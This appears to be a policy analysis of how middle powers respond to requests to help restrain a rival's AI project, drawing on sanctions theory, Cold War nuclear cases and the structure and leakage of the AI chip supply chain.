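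The state leading a sanctions effort can convince others that it won't back down by adopting measures that hurt its own economy or by acting through an international institution. Both raise its audience costs, the political damage it would suffer from publicly backing down. Martin found that costly measures were associated with high levels of cooperation in 99 cases of sanctions since 1945. As she acknowledges, the data include only sanctions that were imposed, so they miss every case in which all the states that might have imposed them waited for another to start.

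On this account, American requests have a weakness. European lawmakers complain that Washington wants to block sales of European machines to China while some American firms still sell AI chips there. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," the Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis said, according to Freedom Bunker. The MATCH Act would make the threat against allies more credible by writing it into law, but would not show that the United States was willing to bear comparable losses.

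Drezner examined 110 sanctions episodes from a data set covering 1914 to 1990. Other states did not cooperate in 55.5 per cent of them and cooperated significantly in only 9.1 per cent. Agreement to cooperate was also not enough, because coalitions without the backing of an international organisation won smaller concessions than states acting alone.

Drezner tested several explanations for why sanctions coalitions fail. He found no evidence that they failed because they formed only over the hardest disputes, since cooperation was no more common in disputes between enemies or over territory. Smuggling could not explain the failures either, because the target's losses rose as more states took part, from about 1 per cent of national income with no cooperation to 3.6 per cent with significant cooperation. The remaining explanation was backsliding, in which governments join and later drop out,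 giving the target good reason to wait. International organisations help prevent this by reassuring members about one another, paying those that waver and giving leaders grounds to resist business lobbies.

The American grain embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan shows how quickly sellers can abandon a joint restriction. Argentina and other exporters promised not to exploit the embargo, but within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25 per cent above the market price and Argentina pulled out. Australia and Canada later raised their sales too. In the worked example, suppose another seller's defection cuts the difference the key supplier makes from 0.20 to 0.05. The key supplier's benefit then falls from 20 to 5, and the payment needed to keep it in rises from just over 10 to more than 40.

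The claim that unorganised coalitions do worse than a single state needs some caution, because only 24 of Drezner's episodes had an international organisation behind them. Taken at face value, his estimates also suggest that an organised coalition won larger concessions than a state acting alone only if cooperation was at least modest. The political scientists Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan later found, in a data set of 888 threatened and imposed sanctions, that multilateral sanctions worked better on average than unilateral ones, especially when they concerned a single issue or an institution coordinated them. This finding weakens the case for acting alone more than the case for institutions.

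### Where the theories disagree

Suppose Washington asks a dependent ally to give up a large market while American firms keep selling to China, and no international body backs the request. Snyder's theory predicts that the ally will agree if it fears losing American protection. Martin's predicts that it will hold out until Washington accepts losses too. Drezner's allows for the ally to agree early and for its commitment to weaken as its exporters complain and lose customers to competitors.

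The Dutch refusal fits Martin's prediction best, but it does not rule out Snyder's. If Europeans already doubt that the United States would protect them against Russia, giving up trade with China may make them little safer. A change in American conduct would be a better test. The evidence would favour Martin if the Dutch position softened after the United States stopped its own chip sales to China, and Snyder if the position moved only with American commitments in Europe.

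Theories of cooperation also disagree about whether one state's agreement encourages the next. In free-riding theories, it discourages the next state because others are already doing the job. Martin's work, as Drezner summarises it, finds contagion, with each state gaining more from taking part as others join. Both can be true at different stages. The first of several interchangeable suppliers to withhold goods achieves almost nothing, the one that completes the coalition achieves a great deal, and any that join later are unnecessary.

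Martin links costly leadership to more cooperation among the states imposing sanctions, but in Drezner's results, sanctions that cost the leader more produced smaller concessions from the target. This may be because leaders accept higher costs in harder disputes. Even so, accepting costs that persuade an ally to join may not persuade Beijing to make concessions.

### From full compliance to backfill

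The inequality covers only full acceptance or refusal, but a government can often agree to part of a request. If withholding only its newest machines gave the key supplier 12 of the 20 units of benefit for 9 of the 25 units of cost, the supplier would do that without compensation and refuse the rest. The Netherlands has done something similar, restricting ASML's most advanced machines and requiring licences for some older models while opposing wider controls. Partial compliance can also show loyalty. Peh and colleagues cite Japan's decision in the first Gulf War to contribute money but no combat troops.

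Delay keeps other options open while a government learns whether the requesting state means what it says. In Snyder's theory, delay also helps because a weak and ambiguous commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally. Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, told its parliament in September that it was considering an invitation to join WAICO. Kazakhstan had already joined both and, as of August, was the only country known to have done so. The line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" in the draft American letter was aimed at this kind of hedging.

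A state that has something the requester wants can bargain over its cooperation. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example. According to Chatham House, the country used its capital and energy to gain access to advanced American models and a place in the American data-centre network. It still depends on American technology, but it got more for its alignment than most states did. Leicht thinks few other middle powers have tried this, because a government that underrates AI also underrates what it could ask for.

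An ally that dislikes a request can try to change it without walking away. Peh and colleagues use South Korea's conduct in several crises over North Korea's nuclear programme to identify three ways a weaker ally can restrain a stronger one: consulting within the alliance, recruiting support from other countries, and talking to the adversary directly. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act resembles this approach. Ministers have lobbied in Washington, and the foreign minister restated the government's opposition in Beijing. Chen (2026) reports in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* that the prime minister called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December, standing beside President Macron, who urged Europeans to show solidarity with a member under economic pressure.

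A state that simply refuses to help restrain a project keeps its existing trade as it was. It can go further and backfill, selling what others have stopped selling and profiting from their restraint, as Argentina did with grain. Most states asked to help restrain an AI project could not backfill because they have no substitutes for the missing goods.

Some weak states may instead tie their future to one great power. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a hugely destructive war. If each condition had a 70 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, the chance of meeting all three would be only about a third. Even then, the weaker state would depend on its patron's goodwill.

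### How a request can alarm the target

A coalition that its members consider defensive can look like encirclement to the country outside it. Snyder notes that before the First World War, Edward Grey understood that Britain's tightening ties with France and Russia were frightening Germany, but felt unable to loosen them because he feared France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. Snyder thought superpowers had more freedom to conciliate each other because they depended less on their allies. Washington loses some of that freedom when a chip restriction relies on several irreplaceable suppliers.

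On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It mentions "hostile actors" but does not name China (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026). China's foreign ministry still warned against "exclusive groupings" the next day. American officials had said when they launched Pax Silica that it was meant to reduce coercive dependencies, not to isolate any country (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). But the new chip rules came out at about the same time as the declaration, so Beijing had little reason to rely on that assurance.

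It is hard to say which side began the bloc-building. China first proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Washington launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, so the organisation did not begin as a reply to it. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that WAICO grew from 29 members to 38 in its first month. Each government can cite the other's recruiting to justify its own, as the security dilemma would predict, but two governments seeking dominance would behave in much the same way.

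The target's reaction also changes the value of the asked state's help. If a request leads China to speed up its AI programme or build its own chipmaking machines sooner, the feared harm may grow and the asked state may be less able to reduce it. In the worked example, if such a reaction cut a supplier's contribution from 0.20 to 0.10, the supplier's benefit would halve to 10, but the supplier would still have given up the trade.

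## How states answered such requests about nuclear programmes

The closest precedents for these requests concern nuclear weapons. Since the early 1960s the United States has repeatedly asked other governments to help keep a third country from getting or expanding a nuclear arsenal, and in 1969 a Soviet official raised with the United States the idea of destroying China's arsenal. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which centrifuges can produce, or plutonium, which a reprocessing plant extracts from used reactor fuel. Later disputes were mostly about sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Power reactors caused less alarm, so states that received these requests had some room to compromise.

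### Washington asks Moscow about China, 1963–64

One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to trace his response. In January 1963, Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with Moscow was to halt or delay China's bomb. In April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the Soviets would help, but thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether air strikes on Chinese nuclear plants led to a wider war or made China give in.

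In May McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, proposed to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that they privately exchange views on the Chinese programme. Dobrynin complained instead about the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would have given West Germany a say in the use of nuclear weapons. His complaint suggested that Moscow might want the fleet abandoned in return for cooperating on China. In January the diplomat Averell Harriman had already written to Kennedy proposing a deal in which the two superpowers would keep nuclear weapons from both Germany and China. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes his letter. In June Kennedy raised the idea of giving up the NATO fleet, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. That month William Foster, the head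 of the American arms control agency, said that with Soviet help China could be dealt with "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities", according to a diary entry in Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014).

Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban. Kennedy told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. Harriman reported in a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* that he had raised China whenever he could, without success. Khrushchev denied that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union and predicted that having the bomb would make China more restrained. He also said he could not agree to isolate China while France was refusing to join the test ban.

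These may not have been his real reasons. In the State Department intelligence memorandum *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963) concluded that Moscow clearly opposed a Chinese bomb and might even dread it. The Soviet Union had once promised China a sample bomb, but it never delivered one and had cut off its nuclear aid by 1960. In Hughes's view, Moscow had since done almost everything short of drastic measures to slow China down. Moscow also saw little urgency, because it thought China's weak economy would delay a serious arsenal for many years.

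Khrushchev was also competing with Mao for the leadership of world communism. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson judge that he could not have discussed action against another socialist country without serious political damage. Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted to use the test ban to isolate China among developing countries. If so, the treaty let him put pressure on Beijing without joining an American campaign against it. Moscow probably feared the Chinese project but expected that helping openly would do it serious harm, and Washington never made a firm offer to compensate for that harm.

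Bundy tried again with Dobrynin on 25 September 1964. According to his note of the conversation in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXX, China*, Dobrynin treated a Chinese bomb as more or less a fact already and said it would have only a psychological effect in Asia. Ten days earlier, President Johnson and his advisers had decided against an unprovoked American strike. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, had argued that bombing two key sites would delay China's programme two to five years. Robert Johnson of the State Department replied that the United States would then have to strike again, and that a Chinese bomb would change little except psychologically. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

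### Moscow sounds out Washington, 1969

By 1969 China had a small nuclear arsenal and was fighting Soviet troops along their border. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), which publishes the American record, leaves open whether Davydov was testing reactions to a real plan, trying to intimidate China, or both. If he was making a request, it was for the United States not to intervene.

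The State Department called the question a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet strike at less than even. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, disagreed, writing that the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on his staff, thought that a limited war between the Soviet Union and China would be no disaster for the United States and might solve the problem of China's bomb. Academic consultants to the State Department warned that an attack would strengthen Mao and destabilise Asia and Europe. They also worried that Beijing might suspect the United States of colluding with Moscow, and advised the government to avoid appearing to do so.

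President Nixon had already told his National Security Council on 14 August that the United States would not join the Soviets against China. He was secretly seeking better relations with Beijing, and a China hostile to Moscow was useful to him. The Soviets did not strike. But Washington revealed the Soviet inquiries in late August without saying where it stood, and Chinese leaders wrongly concluded that it was backing Moscow. They put the army on full alert, and most of the leaders left Beijing in October. A state that quietly refuses such a request may therefore get little credit from the target.

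China's nuclear programme was more dangerous in 1969 than in 1963, but Washington was less willing to see it destroyed because relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China had changed, and China now looked like a possible partner. A middle power's fear of Chinese or American AI could change just as quickly, even if the AI systems stayed the same.

### European sales to South Korea, Pakistan and Brazil

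India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States then became much more worried about the plants its allies were selling.

In 1975 France agreed to sell South Korea a reprocessing plant. The United States objected to France but put most of its pressure on South Korea, which relied on American troops and wanted American financing for a power reactor. Canada also made the sale of a reactor conditional on South Korea giving up the plant. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. France accepted this with little resistance because South Korea had withdrawn, so France did not have to break a contract at the request of the United States.

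The same approach failed with Pakistan, which signed a contract for a French reprocessing plant in 1976. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, offered the Pakistani prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, American attack aircraft if he gave up the plant and warned that Pakistan could lose aid if he did not. Bhutto refused. France announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, but it insisted on honouring the Pakistani contract. As evidence grew that Pakistan wanted a bomb, France proposed changing the design so that the plant would not produce pure plutonium. Pakistan rejected the change, and France pulled out in 1978. This closed the plutonium route, but Pakistan was by then also pursuing enriched uranium, with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

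West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. In early 1977 the Carter administration asked West Germany to drop the enrichment and reprocessing parts. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt refused to break the agreement, although his government soon said it would approve no new exports of reprocessing technology. The German nuclear industry badly needed the orders. West Germany also had reasons to resent the request. The United States had stopped taking new orders for reactor fuel in 1974, which made it look like an unreliable supplier, and the American company Westinghouse, which had sold Brazil its first reactor, was a competitor. Debt and technical trouble did more to shrink the project than American pressure, and only one of the eight reactors had entered service by the early 2000s. Brazil also ran its own secret enrichment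 programme but never built a bomb.

### Russia and Iran

In January 1995 Russia signed a contract worth about $800 million to finish a power reactor at Bushehr in Iran, which a German company had abandoned after the 1979 revolution. The Russian atomic energy minister also agreed to discuss selling Iran a centrifuge plant. President Clinton asked Boris Yeltsin to stop both. At a summit that May, Yeltsin agreed to drop the centrifuge plant but went ahead with the reactor.

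The Russian nuclear industry badly needed money after the Soviet collapse, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allowed the sale of power reactors under inspection. A centrifuge plant would have earned Russia less and been much harder to justify. Russia later agreed to supply the fuel for Iran's reactor and take it back after use, which reduced the risk that Iran would extract plutonium from the spent fuel. The reactor began supplying electricity in 2011. By then, Iran had bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's smuggling network.

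Washington also approached Ukraine, where a factory was due to supply turbines for Bushehr. Ukraine withdrew in 1998 and got a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in return. Its withdrawal did little to stop the project, because a Russian factory supplied the turbines instead.

### China and North Korea

American presidents have long asked China to use its economic power over North Korea, which depends on it for most of its trade and fuel. China has partly agreed. It hosted six-country talks on the North's nuclear programme from 2003, voted for United Nations sanctions after the first North Korean test in 2006, and in 2017 accepted limits on oil exports to the North. It has never been willing to cut off the oil entirely, and in 2022 China and Russia vetoed further sanctions. North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017.

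Most analysts think China dislikes North Korea's nuclear weapons but fears the country's collapse more, because a collapse could send refugees across the border and leave a united Korea allied with the United States. China's trade with North Korea is too small to explain its caution. In 2017 President Trump offered China a better trade deal if it solved the problem, but that could not remove its fear of a collapse. China's internal records are closed, so this explanation has weaker support than those for 1963 and 1969.

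### Fear, commerce and autonomy

Governments usually had several reasons for their answers, so the ratings below are rough judgements. Autonomy here means not wanting to be seen taking orders from the requesting state or siding with it.

| Asked state and target | Answer | Fear of the target's programme | Commerce | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, on China (1963–64) | Refused | Real but not urgent | None | Strong |
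| United States, on China (1969) | Did not support a strike | Falling | None | Weak |
| France, on South Korea (1975–76) | Let the buyer cancel | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| France, on Pakistan (1976–78) | Refused, then withdrew | Rising | Strong | Strong |
| West Germany, on Brazil (1977) | Kept the deal, limited later sales | Low | Strong | Strong |
| Russia, on Iran (1995) | Dropped centrifuges, kept reactor | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
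| China, on North Korea (since 2003) | Partly agreed | Less than fear of collapse | Weak | Moderate |

Commerce is the main explanation for Bushehr, while China's answers on North Korea came mainly from fear of what restraint might cause. The French and German governments had both commercial and autonomy reasons to refuse, so it is impossible to tell from the record whether either would have refused with no money at stake. Khrushchev's 1963 refusal is the clearest sign that autonomy can matter without commerce, but he was protecting his standing among communist parties rather than avoiding reliance on an American patron.

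The sellers usually gave up future sales or the most dangerous item and kept the business they already had. The exception was France, which withdrew from its deal with Pakistan, but only after it had its own reasons to distrust Pakistan. Pressure on South Korea, a buyer, worked better than pressure on any of the sellers because South Korea depended on the United States. Washington has no comparable leverage over China, so the South Korean case is a poor guide to restraining Chinese AI.

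### When rivals help each other

The two superpowers eventually worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that widespread restraint required both voluntary compliance and coercion. Some states would comply only under coercion, and coercing them was feasible for the superpowers only because most others complied willingly. This argument combines two common views of the NPT. One treats it as a grand bargain, in which most countries give up nuclear weapons voluntarily because they gain from others doing the same. The other treats it as a cartel, in which the countries that already have the weapons force the rest to go without.

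Coercion also required the superpowers to collude. If Washington threatened a country and Moscow protected it, the threat would be weak. Each superpower might also be tempted to let its own allies have the bomb if the other did. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers learned to prefer collusion after the bomb's early spread disrupted their own alliances. France and China became harder to control as they built their arsenals. By helping its rival stop new nuclear states, a superpower also protected its authority over its own allies.

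The theory therefore predicts that rivals will help each other once both have seen how a new nuclear power affects their alliances and can concentrate their efforts on a few holdouts. It does not predict that either will help disarm itself. The timing fits fairly well. Moscow refused to act against China in 1963 and 1964, but the two superpowers completed the NPT in 1968. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, and Washington, Moscow and several European governments pressed South Africa to stop. South Africa abandoned the test but went on to build six bombs, which it later dismantled.

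Coe and Vaynman also document collusion in negotiating and enforcing the treaty, and find support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had not found. Such effects are hard to estimate because threats that work never have to be carried out. More than 30 countries have explored the nuclear option and only nine have weapons today, but some of the others would have stopped anyway because of the cost or because they felt safe.

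Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* puts more weight on local rivalries. In its model, pairs of neighbouring states face prisoner's dilemmas over the bomb, and the superpowers combine a general treaty with threats and bribes tailored to particular countries. The pressure on South Korea and the offer of aircraft to Pakistan look like such threats and bribes, and neither required Soviet help. American success with an ally is therefore weak evidence of superpower collusion. Cases like South Africa, in which the rival superpower volunteered information, are better evidence but much rarer.

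Rivalry could also spread the technology. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) describes research by Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller on the 1950s, when both superpowers abandoned secrecy and began sharing nuclear technology with their allies. Soon afterwards, the two countries jointly created the International Atomic Energy Agency to put safeguards on such help. In January 2026, the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warned that growing competition between the United States, China and Russia was eroding the system that superpower cooperation had supported.

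Applied to AI, the theory suggests that Washington and Beijing might cooperate to stop a third country, or a terrorist group, from building a dangerous system. It gives no reason for Beijing to accept limits on its own project while the American one continues. If the two countries jointly enforced an agreement that bound them both, this would differ from the superpowers' arrangement in the 1970s, when they kept their own arsenals.

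### How far the nuclear analogy goes

None of these requests involved a middle power restraining a superpower. France and West Germany risked angering Pakistan or Brazil, neither of which could do them much harm. A state that helps restrain China's AI development risks retaliation from one of the world's largest economies.

The target's programme is also worth more to the asked state in the AI case than in the nuclear cases. France stood to gain a single contract from a Pakistani reprocessing plant, and the Soviet Union stood to gain nothing from a Chinese bomb except a stronger communist camp. An AI project can produce models that businesses and public services in the asked state use every day. If the asked state helps to hold the project back, it could lose export income and also access to a useful technology, which was not at stake in most of the nuclear cases.

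Nuclear sellers could compromise because civilian and military technology were partly separable. Russia could sell a reactor without a centrifuge plant, and inspectors could count the fuel. The separation was imperfect, and India had used a research reactor to make plutonium for a nuclear explosive. AI chips are general-purpose, so their civilian and military uses can't be separated as neatly. A state asked to withhold chips can limit the number or quality it sells, but that also restricts civilian uses.

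AI progress is harder to observe than nuclear progress, although nuclear intelligence was less reliable than it may seem in hindsight. In August 1964 American satellites photographed a test tower at Lop Nur in western China. The CIA still judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, because it assumed the first bomb would use plutonium and knew of no reactor that could have made enough. But a plant at Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, and China tested a bomb seven weeks after the estimate. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. A nuclear explosion at least proves that a country has a bomb, whereas no single test would show every government that a rival had reached AGI. A state asked to make a sacrifice over AI would therefore find it harder to judge whether the danger was real and whether its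 sacrifice had reduced it.

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes. This could make requests easier to enforce, because a company that needs foreign customers and suppliers has more to lose than a weapons laboratory. It could also make them harder for a state to accept, since its own companies may invest in the project or depend on its products.

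The risk of losing control of AI is the difference from the nuclear cases that most favours restraint. Khrushchev could believe that Chinese bombs would be aimed at someone else, and France had little reason to fear a Pakistani one. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would threaten the state receiving the request, whoever built it. A government that believed in this danger would have a stronger motive to help than most states that received such requests about nuclear programmes, but it would also have reason to ask what the requesting state was doing about its own project.

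## How the AI chip supply chain can be used to hold a project back

Governments that want to slow an AI project have an advantage over those that tried to slow nuclear programmes, because far fewer companies make what an AI project needs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Such a step is a chokepoint, because one producer, or its government, can cut off supply. Making a chip also requires every step, so a country that loses access to one can't make up for it with more of another.

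### From design software to the data centre

An AI chip begins as a design, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that run the world's AI. Its engineers arrange billions of transistors using specialised software. Most of this software comes from three firms, the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA. TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) gives the three a combined 74 per cent of the world market in 2024, while *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their share above 85 per cent.

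A factory then uses light to print the design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, in a process called lithography. The densest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes. ASML also makes older types of machine that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, as do Nikon and Canon in Japan. A factory can print finer details with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and costs more.

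The most important factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Its share of all contract chipmaking, which includes chips for phones and televisions, is lower, at 72.5% in Q2 according to the Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor, supplies that data quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company lead the HBM market, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). The last manufacturing step, packaging, joins the processor and memory on a thin base with thousands of tiny wires. TSMC also does most of the packaging for Nvidia.

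Finished chips go into data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

| Stage | Leading firms | Home governments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, United States, Germany | 32%, 29%, 13% (2024) |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Over 60% of AI compute |
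| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | All EUV machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, China | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4% (second quarter of 2026) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, South Korea, United States | 50%, 33%, 18% (second quarter of 2026, rounded) |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Most leading AI chips |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI compute (end of 2025) |

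Beijing would struggle to use the same supply chain to hold back an American project. Nvidia does rely on Taiwanese factories, Dutch chipmaking machines and mostly Korean memory, but these suppliers depend on American technology and customers, and their governments depend on American protection.

### How American rules reach foreign factories

Only some of these stages take place in the United States, but its export rules cover many goods made elsewhere. An American product remains subject to the rules after it leaves the country, so a company in Singapore may need an American licence to resell it to China. The rules also cover a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. Under the foreign direct product rule, they cover certain foreign-made goods even without American parts, if the goods are made using American technology or software, or in a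 factory whose essential equipment derives from such technology or software.

In 2020 the United States began requiring foreign chipmakers that use American machines to get a licence before filling orders from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei designed its own chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. TSMC's factories use American machines, so the rule applied to them, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. A manufacturer that defies the rule risks losing American machines, software and spare parts. Even the EUV machines made by the Dutch company ASML contain light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. The rule would not affect a factory that used only Chinese technology, which gives China a strong reason to build one.

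Since October 2022 Washington has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips as a class. Exporters need a licence to send them to China, and Washington refuses one by default, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also told the three big chip-design software firms to stop selling to China without a licence, TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) reports. The order covered Siemens even though it is German-owned.

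American policy has changed often enough to weaken these powers. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped four-month-old rules that had capped chip exports to most of the world. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips in China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). One licensing decision can outweigh years of restriction. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

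### Why a cut-off works slowly

Chips already in a data centre keep running when deliveries stop, so a cut-off holds a project back mainly by letting others pull ahead. How fast the project falls behind depends on how quickly the others add chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. That estimate covers only new chips, so using it as the growth rate of the total stock is an assumption.

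Suppose a target holds 20 units of compute out of a world total of 100, and everyone else's stock grows 2.5-fold each year.

| | At the cut-off | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else's stock | 80 | 200 | 500 |
| Target's stock if it adds nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Target's share | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Target's share if its stock grows by half each year | 20% | 13% | 8% |

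The last row shows that a leaky restriction still reduces the target's share, but more slowly. Stanford HAI reports faster growth in total compute, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the share of a target that added no compute would fall to 7 per cent after one year and 2 per cent after two. China's real share is smaller than the example's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China made itself, and 72 per cent in the United States.

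A falling share hurts a country that is trying to win a race, but the target can still train any model it could train before, and better algorithms let it do more with the same chips. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites research showing that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the target's 20 units could train a model that would have needed 160 units at the start, more than the whole world had then. Its rivals would also benefit from better algorithms, and they would stay ahead because they have far more chips. A cut-off is therefore better at preserving a lead than at keeping a dangerous level of capability permanently out of reach.

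Restrictions on the earlier stages take even longer to have an effect. When the United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI calculates that this was enough for one to two million AI chips and expects it to run out in 2026, about two years after the restriction. Lithography machines last much longer than memory stocks. Chinese factories bought many DUV machines while they could, and these will keep making chips as long as someone can repair them. Refusing to service these machines could therefore have an effect sooner than refusing to sell more. A government that expected AGI within a year would gain little from either measure.

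### How restraint leaks

Smuggling is the best-documented leak in export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China as much computing power as 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The figure combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press reports about diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each is likely to sell.

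The two methods gave middle estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although the methods draw on some of the same reports. The combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. One estimate for 2024 alone, from CNAS (2025), is about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

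The largest known case involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Trade records suggest that Malaysia is another route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026) found much smaller purchases, tracing at least 56 restricted chips to Chinese universities and research institutes, which bought them as part of larger contracts with companies that lacked the proper credentials.

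Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips. He also said that it had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator, but was still investigating. Press reports cited by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's inspections had accounted for about 86,000. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. Huang gave no total that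 would narrow the estimates of smuggling. Nvidia is introducing software to track its chips, and Congress is considering two bills that would add export controls.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The practice was generally legal before the American rules of November 2026. Its scale is unknown because cloud companies do not publish the figure, if they track it at all (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*). Renting is easier to reverse than smuggling, because the host country can order the data centre to close an account but can't recall a chip that is already in Shanghai.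 A government that wanted leverage over a Chinese project might therefore prefer renting to smuggling or sales.

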